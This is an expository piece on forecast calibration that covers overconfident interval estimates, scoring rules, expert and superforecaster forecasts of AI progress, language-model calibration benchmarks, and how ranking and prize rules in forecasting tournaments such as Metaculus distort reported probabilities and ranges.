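In *Overconfidence* (1999), Klayman, Soll and two colleagues asked people for 90 per cent ranges for general-knowledge quantities, and the ranges contained the right answer 43 per cent of the time. If people's errors follow a bell curve around the truth, ranges with that coverage are about a third as wide as they should be. People were far less overconfident on questions with two possible answers.

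In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman asked people questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. How often people's ranges contained the answer depended heavily on how the question was put. When people gave an 80 per cent range as a single answer, it contained the true value about 40 per cent of the time. When they gave a low, a middle and a high value as separate answers, the range contained it closer to 60 per cent of the time. At worst, the ranges were 40 per cent as wide as good calibration required.

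Part of such a shortfall arises because widths vary, even if they are right on average. Suppose half of a forecaster's "80 per cent" ranges are half as wide as they should be and the other half are one and a half times as wide. For a bell curve, the narrow ranges contain the outcome 48 per cent of the time and the wide ones 95 per cent, so overall coverage is about 71 per cent. Soll and Klayman allowed for this effect and concluded that most of the shortfall came from ranges that were too narrow on average.

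Audiences give forecasters little reason to do better. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, showed people two estimates of what the US federal government spent on education in 1987. One was 18 to 20 billion dollars and the other was 20 to 40 billion. The true figure was 22.5 billion, so only the wide range was right, yet about 80 per cent of people preferred the narrow one. Yaniv and Foster explained such choices with a penalty that has two parts:

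- the distance from the middle of the range to the truth, divided by the width of the range
- a constant times the logarithm of the width.

The narrow education estimate scores better under this formula if the constant is more than about 0.6. With a constant that high, a forecaster with a bell-shaped belief who wanted to please an audience that judged by the formula would do best to give a range with less than a 50 per cent chance of containing the truth.

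The preference is not necessarily a mistake, since nobody had said how sure the estimates were meant to be. The narrow estimate has the better interval score if both are 60 per cent ranges (14.5 against 20), but the wide one does if both are 80 per cent ranges (20 against 27).

### Quantiles or probabilities

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared two ways of asking about a quantity. They recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys, five of which contained forecasting questions, such as the closing value of the dollar against the rouble on a given day. In one format, people typed their 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent quantiles. In the other, they divided 100 per cent among five bins, such as "less than 80" and "80 to 85".

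Quantile forecasts distinguished good forecasters from poor ones much better than bin forecasts did. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with bins. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66 per cent of the variation in people's first and last scores with quantiles, against 17 per cent with bins. A simulation by Zhu and colleagues suggests why. Bin scores bunch together when the outcome is where most people expected. When it is far from there, the only perfect scores go to poor forecasters who happened to put extreme probabilities on the right bin.

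These figures measure how consistent people are, not whether their ranges were wide enough. The quantile format also confused some people. Some entered their numbers in descending order, and others gave numbers that rose and then fell, as if they were drawing a bell curve. If a forecaster means 10 and 90 as the 10 and 90 per cent quantiles but swaps them, and the outcome is 50, the two pinball losses add up to 72 instead of 8. A platform can reject numbers that are out of order, or sort them, but sorting can't recover what people meant by numbers that rose and then fell.

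### Paying people to be honest

A proper score helps only if people respond to it as the theory assumes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, using the binarized scoring rule. Under this rule, the forecaster wins a fixed prize with probability one minus the Brier penalty, so even someone who dislikes risk should report honestly. Participants knew the objective chance of the event, so the researchers could tell which reports were false.

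When participants received full information about the payments, more than 40 per cent of their reports were false, and only 15 per cent of participants told the truth every time. Most of the errors were in the direction of 50 per cent. Participants told the truth most often when the researchers withheld the numbers.

The payments may explain why people lean towards 50 per cent. Somebody who believes 20 per cent and reports it has a 96 per cent chance of the prize if the event does not happen and a 36 per cent chance if it does. Reporting 30 per cent changes those chances to 91 and 51. That can seem like a good trade, although the overall chance of winning falls from 84 to 83 per cent. A platform that explains its scoring formula in detail may therefore get less honest answers than one that just tells people that honesty gives them the best chance of winning. Danz and colleagues tested single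 probabilities, so their results don't show how people would treat the ends of a range.

### Too narrow, or centred too low?

Low coverage can come from two faults. The table shows both for 80 per cent ranges when the outcome follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Lower interval scores are better.

| Ranges | Coverage | Outcomes above | Outcomes below | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
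| Correct | 80% | 10% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Right centre, a third too narrow | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3.9 |
| Right width, centre one standard deviation too low | 60% | 39% | 1% | 5.3 |
| The same low centre, width raised by 44% | 80% | 20% | under 1% | 4.8 |

The direction of the misses indicates whether ranges are too narrow or too low, which coverage alone does not. As the last row shows, a forecaster whose ranges are too low can restore 80 per cent coverage by widening them, but will still score much worse than one who shifts them upward.

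### The forecasting tournament of 2022

In 2022, 169 people made predictions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which have now resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that occurred. Three are results on MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic subjects) and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

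| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we read each figure as the chance of doing at least that well, the superforecasters' central 80 per cent ranges would have missed three of the four results, while the experts' would have missed only the Olympiad result. If the forecasts are treated as bell curves, the results were on average 1.4 standard deviations above the superforecasters' centre and about 0.75 above the experts'. All four results were on the high side, so the obvious fault was that the forecasts were centred too low.

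The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

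Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to many questions being about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, but it still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

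### LEAP's quartiles

LEAP, the institute's monthly survey, asks its members for 25, 50 and 75 per cent quantiles for most quantities (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The outer two form a central 50 per cent interval, so half of all outcomes should fall outside it. For example, the median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18 per cent of US work hours by 2030, and gave a 75 per cent chance that the figure would be at least 9 per cent.

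Several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 were out of date within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey, run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, in which members predicted the best result on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models one each. The difference between 14 and 33 per cent is about three problems.

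In the spring of 2026, the panel predicted the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, a stricter version of the measure in Cotra's forecast. From a baseline of 1.5 hours, experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

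These are medians, so they show that the centres were low but not how wide the ranges were. They are also a biased sample, like questions that resolve early. The best result so far can only rise, so only forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong before the deadline. In May or October, underestimates will therefore make up a larger share of the settled end-of-year forecasts than they will in the final count.

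The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly an AI system that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work. If that happens, the expert's quantiles for the year are 2039, 2050 and 2065. These quantiles leave out the 20 per cent chance of no such agreement this century, so 2050 is not an ordinary median. Including that chance gives about a 40 per cent chance of agreement by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065.

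### What disagreement shows about width

Murphy and colleagues also find that the uncertainty each expert expresses accounts for 49 per cent of the variance in experts' forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounts for the other 51 per cent. A typical expert's range is therefore about 30 per cent narrower than a range that covers the views of the whole panel, since the square root of 0.49 is 0.7.

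That split is a clue to whether individual ranges are wide enough. Whatever the outcome *y* turns out to be,

average of (*m* − *y*)² = (*M* − *y*)² + average of (*m* − *M*)²,

where *m* is one expert's mean forecast and *M* is the mean of the panel. The last term is the disagreement between experts. If the experts' ranges have the right width, the average on the left should match, over many questions, the variance that the experts themselves state. Disagreement can then never be larger than stated uncertainty, and the two are equal only if the panel's mean is exactly right every time.

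LEAP's shares are 51 and 49. This difference is too small to mean much, especially since it depends on the shape that Murphy and colleagues assume beyond each expert's quartiles. But any error in the panel's mean adds to the experts' squared errors. If that error is typically as large as the gap between an expert and the panel, the squared errors are about 102 on the same scale, compared with a stated 49, so the experts' ranges need to be about 1.4 times as wide. The early results on programming and time horizons suggest that the panel's error is not small.

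### One forecaster's record

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, reviewed those forecasts in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he found that the outcomes for three of the formal forecasts fell inside the stated ranges and two fell outside, both because progress was much faster than forecast.

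| Quantity | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 per cent time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026, range about 5 to 9 | On track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Range included the result | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
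| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Perhaps too high, but within the range |

Three out of five is a good record if these are LEAP's 25th-to-75th percentile ranges, which should contain the outcome two or three times in five. Even if they were 80 per cent ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

Todd's explanation of the errors is more useful than the tally. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, and the fast one continued. The halfway point was a defensible median. But if the two trends are equally likely, the 25 per cent quantile is around the slow trend and the 75 per cent quantile is around the fast one, so a 50 per cent range should have reached both. Todd also reports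 not fully appreciating that a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent can be as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

Other forecasts did worse. Todd reports a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

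A few forecasts erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes very rapid progress towards superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July 2026 their preliminary estimate was 75 per cent. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

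### Many questions, one trend

Most of the misses had one cause, so they are weaker evidence that AI forecasters are badly calibrated than the same number of independent misses would be.

The chance of all four tournament results happening together depends heavily on how closely they were linked. If they were independent, all four would happen in about 1 in 32,000 tournaments if the superforecasters' probabilities were accurate, and about 1 in 500 if the experts' were. If one hidden variable, the speed of AI progress, decided all four, the chance would be that of the least likely result, about 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The true chance for each group lies somewhere between its two figures. Results this unlikely count against the superforecasters' view of AI, but they don't show how wide the superforecasters' ranges are in general.

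More questions of the same kind add little information. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.8, the average of five errors is as informative as 1.2 independent errors, and the average of a thousand is only as informative as 1.25. A better test needs questions whose outcomes have different causes, like the green-technology questions, or many years of forecasts about AI.

### Language models on a thousand questions

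Language models can answer a thousand unrelated questions in an afternoon, which removes much of this problem. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90 per cent ranges on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles. The questions included the 2025 shortfall in silver supply and the number of confirmed deaths in an air crash. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles before answering.

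No model reached 90 per cent. The last column below shows roughly how much wider each model's ranges would need to be to reach that level if its errors followed a bell curve centred on zero.

| Model | Coverage of 90 per cent ranges | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 1.5 times |
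| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 1.7 times |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 1.9 times |

With 1,000 varied questions, chance accounts for only a point or two of the shortfall. The models gave wider ranges on questions where their central guesses were worse, but did not widen them enough.

Qin and Andriushchenko also used the mean log interval score, which is the average interval score computed on logarithms. GPT-5.4 scored 7.0 or above at 7.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.0, where lower is better. If the logarithms are natural ones, a model would score 7.0 if its ranges always contained the answer and the top of each range was 1,100 times the bottom. The models' actual ranges were much narrower, so much of the penalty must come from ranges that missed the answer by large factors.

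When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without naming a probability, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75 to 68 per cent and its score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. The change for Claude Opus 4.6 was similar. Models' coverage was also below the requested level when they were asked for 80 or 95 per cent ranges, and the gap was largest at 95.

Extra reasoning helped some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 73 per cent at the highest, while GPT-5.1 did best at a middle setting. Models that made more searches on a question had lower coverage, about 65 per cent after five rounds compared with 86 per cent after one. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because the models searched longer on harder questions.

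In the same study, coverage was above 80 per cent for most models when the true answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65 per cent for most when it exceeded 100,000. This gap is partly an artefact, because sorting questions by their answers makes any forecaster look worse at the extremes. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives the range 1 to 100 on many similar questions, the 5 per cent of outcomes above 100 are all misses. Sorting by the size of the forecast would avoid this.

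The questions come from business, politics, transport, sport and other news, so the results don't show how models do on AI progress in particular.

### Why asking for more confidence is not enough

Other tests suggest that instructions cannot widen models' ranges beyond a certain limit. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) describes FermiEval, a set of estimation problems for which models gave ranges at several confidence levels. As the stated confidence rose, coverage often levelled off well below it. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model works from a truncated version of its own probability distribution. If that version holds only the middle 70 per cent of the probability, a range covering all of it will contain the answer 70 per cent of the time, whether the question asks for 90 per cent confidence or 99.

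*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports a larger shortfall. For every combination of model and reasoning effort, "95 per cent" ranges contained the answer at most 44 per cent of the time, and greater effort had no consistent effect.

Both papers correct the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. The researcher takes questions with known answers, measures how far each answer fell from the model's central guess relative to the stated width, and finds the multiplier that would have given the desired coverage. The researcher then widens the model's ranges on new questions by that multiplier, which was typically between 2 and 5 in the 2026 paper. The method assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for a quantity that keeps accelerating. It is also inefficient when a range is too low, because it extends the range downward as well as upward.

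### Newer models

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on a related skill. Each model received a short story and a table of simulated data and had to estimate how much one thing affects another, often with a 95 per cent range. These are estimates from data, not forecasts, but the true effect is known exactly because the data are simulated.

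Leban and colleagues counted 1,623 numerical answers as materially wrong. In 60 per cent of these, the central estimate was acceptable but the range missed the true value. In another 23 per cent, both the central estimate and the range were wrong. The share with only a wrong range varied little between models, at 62 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 66 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1.

The standard for an "acceptable" central estimate is lenient. The measure of error divides by one plus the size of the effect, so large proportional errors on small effects can still pass. In one problem the true effect was −0.121 and Fable's range ran from −0.048 to 0.013. The central estimate passed, even though the true effect lay below the range by more than the range's full width. Some of these ranges were therefore in the wrong place as well as too narrow.

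The models nearly always calculated their ranges with standard statistical methods, in both the failures and the successes. Those methods account for sampling error. In the example, noisy measurements also pulled the estimate towards zero, and the calculated range did not account for that error.

Most of the other tests of recent models ask for probabilities. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight models 287 yes/no questions dated 1 July 2026. With a search tool, the best three scored slightly better than prices on the prediction market Polymarket on the 54 questions where the two could be compared. But on about a quarter of the 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50 per cent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters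 beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models could score nearly as well as people overall and still give ranges that are too narrow.

Range tests are scarce partly for a practical reason. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) compares language models with specialised programs for predicting data series. The specialised programs each gave nine quantiles, but the language models gave only a median because requests for many quantiles produced formatting errors that persisted on retries. The paper acknowledges that this handicaps the language models. A forecaster who thinks every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely expects a pinball loss of 12.5 if scored on the median alone, but an average of 9.2 if scored on all nine quantiles.

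ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, may fill the gap. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on probability questions. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute warned that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions and add quantile questions in autumn 2026. If superforecasters and AI systems answer the same quantile questions, researchers will be able to compare the widths of their ranges directly. ForecastBench has so far built its automatic questions from data on armed conflict, economics, share prices and Wikipedia. If it keeps to those topics, ranges for AI progress would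 still have to come from surveys like LEAP.

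## How ranks and prizes change what forecasters report

A proper score rewards honesty if forecasters want the best average score, but few contests pay people in proportion to their scores. Most rank the entrants and pay those near the top, so the report that maximizes a forecaster's expected score may not maximize their expected prize. For AI questions, the two reports can be very different.

### From a score to a prize

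Metaculus turns a forecast into money in four steps, starting from the log score. The baseline score compares the forecast's log score with that of a forecast made in total ignorance. On a yes/no question it is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 80 per cent for yes scores 68 points if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no.

Metaculus tournaments use the peer score, which compares a forecaster with the other entrants. It is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of the others', or 50 times for questions about quantities. If three people give an event probabilities of 80, 60 and 50 per cent and it happens, their peer scores are +38, −5 and −33. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. The idea goes back at least to Kilgour and Gerchak's 2004 paper *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive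 Scoring Rules*, in which each forecaster receives their own payment minus the average payment to everybody else. On a single question the peer score is proper, because forecasters cannot change the amount that Metaculus subtracts from their own score.

Metaculus then adds up each member's peer scores over the whole tournament, counting zero for any skipped question and giving some questions more weight than others. It ranks members by this total. Only members with positive totals get prize money, in proportion to the square of their totals.

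Squaring the total breaks the incentive to report honestly. A forecaster who is certain to finish with 100 points has a square of 10,000. One who will finish with either 50 or 150, at even odds, has the same average total but an average square of (2,500 + 22,500)/2 = 12,500. In general, the expected square is the square of the expected total plus the variance of the total, so a forecaster can gain by making the total less predictable.

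Metaculus correctly says that the method is "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions, but "enough" can be a large number. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of a series of independent events has an 80 per cent chance, while everybody else reports 70 per cent, and there are so many entrants that one person's total hardly affects the size of the pot. The table gives the report that earns the forecaster the largest expected prize.

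| Independent questions | Best report | Gain in expected prize over saying 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 91% | 107% |
| 100 | between 83 and 84% | 15% |
| 1,000 | just over 80% | 0.3% |

With 20 questions, exaggerating doubles the expected prize even though it makes the expected total negative. A total of −300 earns the same prize as a total of zero, so the forecaster's many bad results don't reduce the prize, and the few good results are very good. The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the expected total grows in proportion to that number, while the typical size of the random part grows only with its square root.

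Real contests are often about as short as the shortest in the table. One run by the policy research institute RAND and Metaculus had 21 questions, on subjects such as North Korean nuclear tests and coups in Africa. The top five prizes for accuracy ran from $927 down to $615, a much more even spread than in a contest with one winner. If the organisers used the standard formula, the winner's total score was only about 23 per cent higher than the fifth-placed forecaster's. Metaculus has also stopped paying prizes under $50, which gives somebody heading for $45 another reason to gamble.

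The formula that Metaculus used before March 2024 encouraged gambling even more, because a member's share of the prize depended on the exponential of their total score. With a square, a given gamble becomes less attractive as the total grows, but with an exponential it stays equally attractive.

For a quantity, exaggerating means reporting too narrow a range. Suppose everybody else reports exactly the bell curve that a forecaster believes in. An honest report then earns a peer score of zero whatever happens, and no prize. A forecaster who makes the curve 10 per cent narrower on each of 20 independent questions loses a little on average, but has about a 41 per cent chance of a positive total. Making it 10 per cent wider gives about a 34 per cent chance. Differing from the crowd in either direction therefore gives the forecaster a chance at a prize that an honest report does not, and narrowing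 works more often.

The peer score favours an honest wide range when the other ranges are too narrow, as people's and language models' ranges usually are. If everybody else reports a bell curve half as wide as it should be, an honest forecaster with the same centre gains about 40 points a question on average. That forecaster's expected total grows quickly, so they have little need to gamble.

### Contests with one winner

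The incentive to exaggerate is strongest if only the best score wins. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first thinks the event has an 80 per cent chance and the second thinks it has a 90 per cent chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20 per cent chance. If the first instead reports anything above 90, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80 per cent chance.

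Lichtendahl and Winkler's *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) develops a general theory of forecasters who care partly about a proper score and partly about beating a rival. These forecasters typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than the ones they believe, which can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. A reader who knows how much the forecasters care about winning can partly undo the exaggeration.

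Prizes distort reported ranges in the same way. Suppose two forecasters both believe that every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Each reports a central 80 per cent range, and the one with the better interval score takes the whole prize. If both report their honest range, 10 to 90, they tie. If one reports 11 to 89, that forecaster scores better whenever the outcome lies between 10.8 and 89.2, and so wins 78 per cent of the time. The other can respond with a still narrower range. If both keep their ranges centred on 50, each can improve their chance of winning by narrowing further, until both report 25 to 75. Beyond that point, a slightly wider range is more likely to win than a slightly narrower one. Both forecasters then publish "80 per cent" ranges that they believe have only a 50 per cent chance of containing the outcome.

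Competing to win can also give forecasters a reason to move away from a central guess. Witkowski and colleagues consider three forecasters who know that a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three guess 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one instead guesses slightly less than 0.5, that forecaster wins whenever the number is lower than their guess, which is nearly half the time.

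Entrants in real contests think like this. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs one each year on the results of the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said in an interview that the winning method was to model both the games and competitors' likely submissions, then search for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Exaggeration can sometimes help the reader. According to Witkowski and colleagues, Lichtendahl and others showed in 2013 that, in one common model of how forecasters share information, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Averages of honest probabilities tend to be too close to 50 per cent, and exaggeration corrects this. But a platform can make the correction itself, as Metaculus did with its Metaculus Prediction, and can do it better if it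 knows that its members report honestly. The argument for exaggeration is weaker still for quantities, because the ranges people give are usually too narrow even without a prize.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same results.

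Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with odds that depend on the scores. In the simplest case, with one event and *n* forecasters, each starts with a chance of 1/*n*. The organiser then adds 1/*n* times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others, using a proper score that runs from 0 to 1. The chances always add up to 100 per cent. Because each forecaster's chance of winning is itself a proper score, forecasters who only want to win should report honestly.

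When two forecasters compete for a prize and each one's score is one minus the Brier penalty, a forecaster who believes 80 per cent and faces a rival at 90 has a 50.5 per cent chance of winning by reporting 80 and a 49.4 per cent chance by reporting 95. Honest reporting therefore improves the chance of winning only slightly, and the better forecaster is barely more likely to get the prize.

For a contest with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent and forecasters believe they are, forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, and the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. However, that number has to be very large. Suppose one entrant out of 100 is always certain and right, and the other 99 are always certain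 and wrong. The perfect forecaster has only a 2 per cent chance of winning each lottery. In a contest the size of RAND's, with 21 questions, the perfect forecaster has about a 65 per cent chance of winning no lotteries.

These lotteries also need a score with a worst possible value, which the pure log score lacks. Metaculus could get round this because it accepts only probabilities from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, but with the rescaled score, forecasting better would barely raise the chance of winning. In a field of 100, a forecaster who beat the others by 20 peer points on a question would have a 1.03 per cent chance of winning that question's lottery, instead of 1 per cent.

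Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, use a different lottery that makes forecasters approximately honest. The organiser adds up each forecaster's scores and makes the chance of winning proportional to e^(η × total), where η (eta) is a small number the organiser picks. One answer then changes the chance of winning by so little that the chance rises almost in a straight line with the score, so the proper score's incentive to report honestly nearly carries over. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for η below a quarter, no sensible forecaster will report a probability more than 4η away from the one they believe.

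The number of questions this method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, which matches, up to a constant factor, what an organiser would need if everyone were honest anyway. The constant is large, though. With 100 entrants, the proof requires about 166,000 questions to guarantee a 95 per cent chance that the winner's average Brier penalty is within 0.1 of the best. That may well be more than a contest needs, but the formula for the odds also shows that the method selects poorly in short contests. With η at 0.0025, the value used for that guarantee, the best conceivable forecaster in a 21-question contest is at most 5 per cent more likely to win than the worst. Raising η to 0.05 would make the best up to 2.9 times as likely to win as the worst, but the guarantee would then allow reports 20 percentage points away from what people believe.

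Short contests can't reliably identify the best forecaster, whatever the prize rule. Metaculus compares teams of professional forecasters and bots on the same questions, and in the spring of 2026 the professionals led by 1.25 points a question. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the 95 per cent interval ran from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 in the bots'. Showing that a gap of that size was not luck would have taken about eight times as many questions of the same kind. A contest that pays large sums for small differences in score therefore pays mostly for luck, and forecasters can make their scores depend more on luck by exaggerating their forecasts.

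### One pace of progress, many questions

All these results improve with the number of independent questions, but questions about AI are rarely independent because many of the answers depend on the same pace of progress.

If the errors on *N* questions all have the same pairwise correlation ρ, their average is as informative as the average of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent errors. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9, so by this measure a contest with 20 AI questions resembles one with two independent questions. In the table of best reports above, even 20 independent questions were far too few.

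Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, describe an extreme case. One hidden variable sets the probability of every event in the contest to 25 or 75 per cent, with equal chances. Nobody knows which, so the right forecast for each event is 50 per cent. Somebody who says 50 throughout will still look worse than whoever picked the correct one of 25 or 75 throughout.

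The hidden variable could be the pace of AI progress, and each event a milestone that is likely if progress is fast and unlikely if it is slow. The table applies Metaculus' peer scores and squared prizes to three such forecasters and 20 milestones.

| Report on every question | Peer score per question if progress is fast | Peer score per question if progress is slow | Average | Expected share of the prize money |
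|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | +34 | −48 | −7 | 38% |
| 50% | +14 | +14 | +14 | 23% |
| 25% | −48 | +34 | −7 | 38% |

The honest forecaster, who says 50%, has the best average score but the smallest expected prize, even though the correlation between any two milestones in this example is only 0.25. Whether progress is fast or slow, most of the money goes to whoever guessed that pace. The prize rule squares results, which favors exceptional ones, and the honest forecaster never has an exceptional result.

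Metaculus gives less weight to questions that it judges to be highly correlated with others in the same tournament, especially when they belong to one group. If a tournament has five questions about one AI benchmark and 30 about other subjects, this stops the benchmark from deciding the ranking. It can't help if the whole tournament is about AI, because halving every weight halves every total and leaves each forecaster's share of the prize money unchanged.

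Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues extend the η lottery to correlated questions. Their guarantee allows each event to depend strongly on a limited number of others, as elections in the same state do, but the number of questions required grows with the square of that number. The guarantee also requires that the answers to all the remaining questions shift an event's probability only slightly, by at most half a percentage point if the contest is to pick a winner within 0.1 of the best. In the example above, the answers to the other milestones shift it by up to 25 points. The guarantee therefore covers a contest that mixes many unrelated subjects, but not one where a single trend drives every outcome.

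### Staying out

A forecaster who knows less than the others and reports their true beliefs should expect a negative peer score. In the die example, knowing whether the number was odd or even raised a forecaster's average log score by 0.13. In a tournament where everyone else has that information, a forecaster who honestly reports one in six therefore loses an average of 13 peer points per question, while skipping a question scores zero.

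The loss is larger for quantities. Suppose one entrant's belief about the longest time horizon is as wide as Cotra's January forecast, while the others have evidence that lets them honestly give ranges about half as wide. The first entrant expects to lose about 35 points a question.

The crowd's forecast may lose little if everybody who drops out knows less than those who stay, but people have to judge for themselves how much they know. A member who gives a wide range and suspects that the others have better evidence expects a negative score and leaves, while an overconfident member expects a positive score and stays. The contest therefore selects for confidence as well as knowledge. Suppose half the members give a 60 per cent range of 15 to 40 hours for the time horizon and the other half give 19 to 31, all with a median of 24. Averaging everybody's probabilities gives a range of about 17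 to 34 hours. If the first group leaves, the crowd's range shrinks to 19 to 31 without any new information.

Ranking people by their average score gives them a different reason to skip questions, particularly the most uncertain ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that somebody whose average Brier penalty is 0.16 should skip every question with a true probability between 20 and 80 per cent, even if they know that probability exactly, because their expected penalty on it would be higher than 0.16. A forecast between 40 and 60 per cent would worsen their average whatever the outcome.

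Metaculus ranks members by average peer score on one leaderboard, so a member who averages +15 gains nothing there by answering a question where they expect +5. Its other main leaderboard adds up baseline scores, which rewards members for answering as many questions as possible. Metaculus says it wanted to recognise both people who research a few questions deeply and people who forecast on many.

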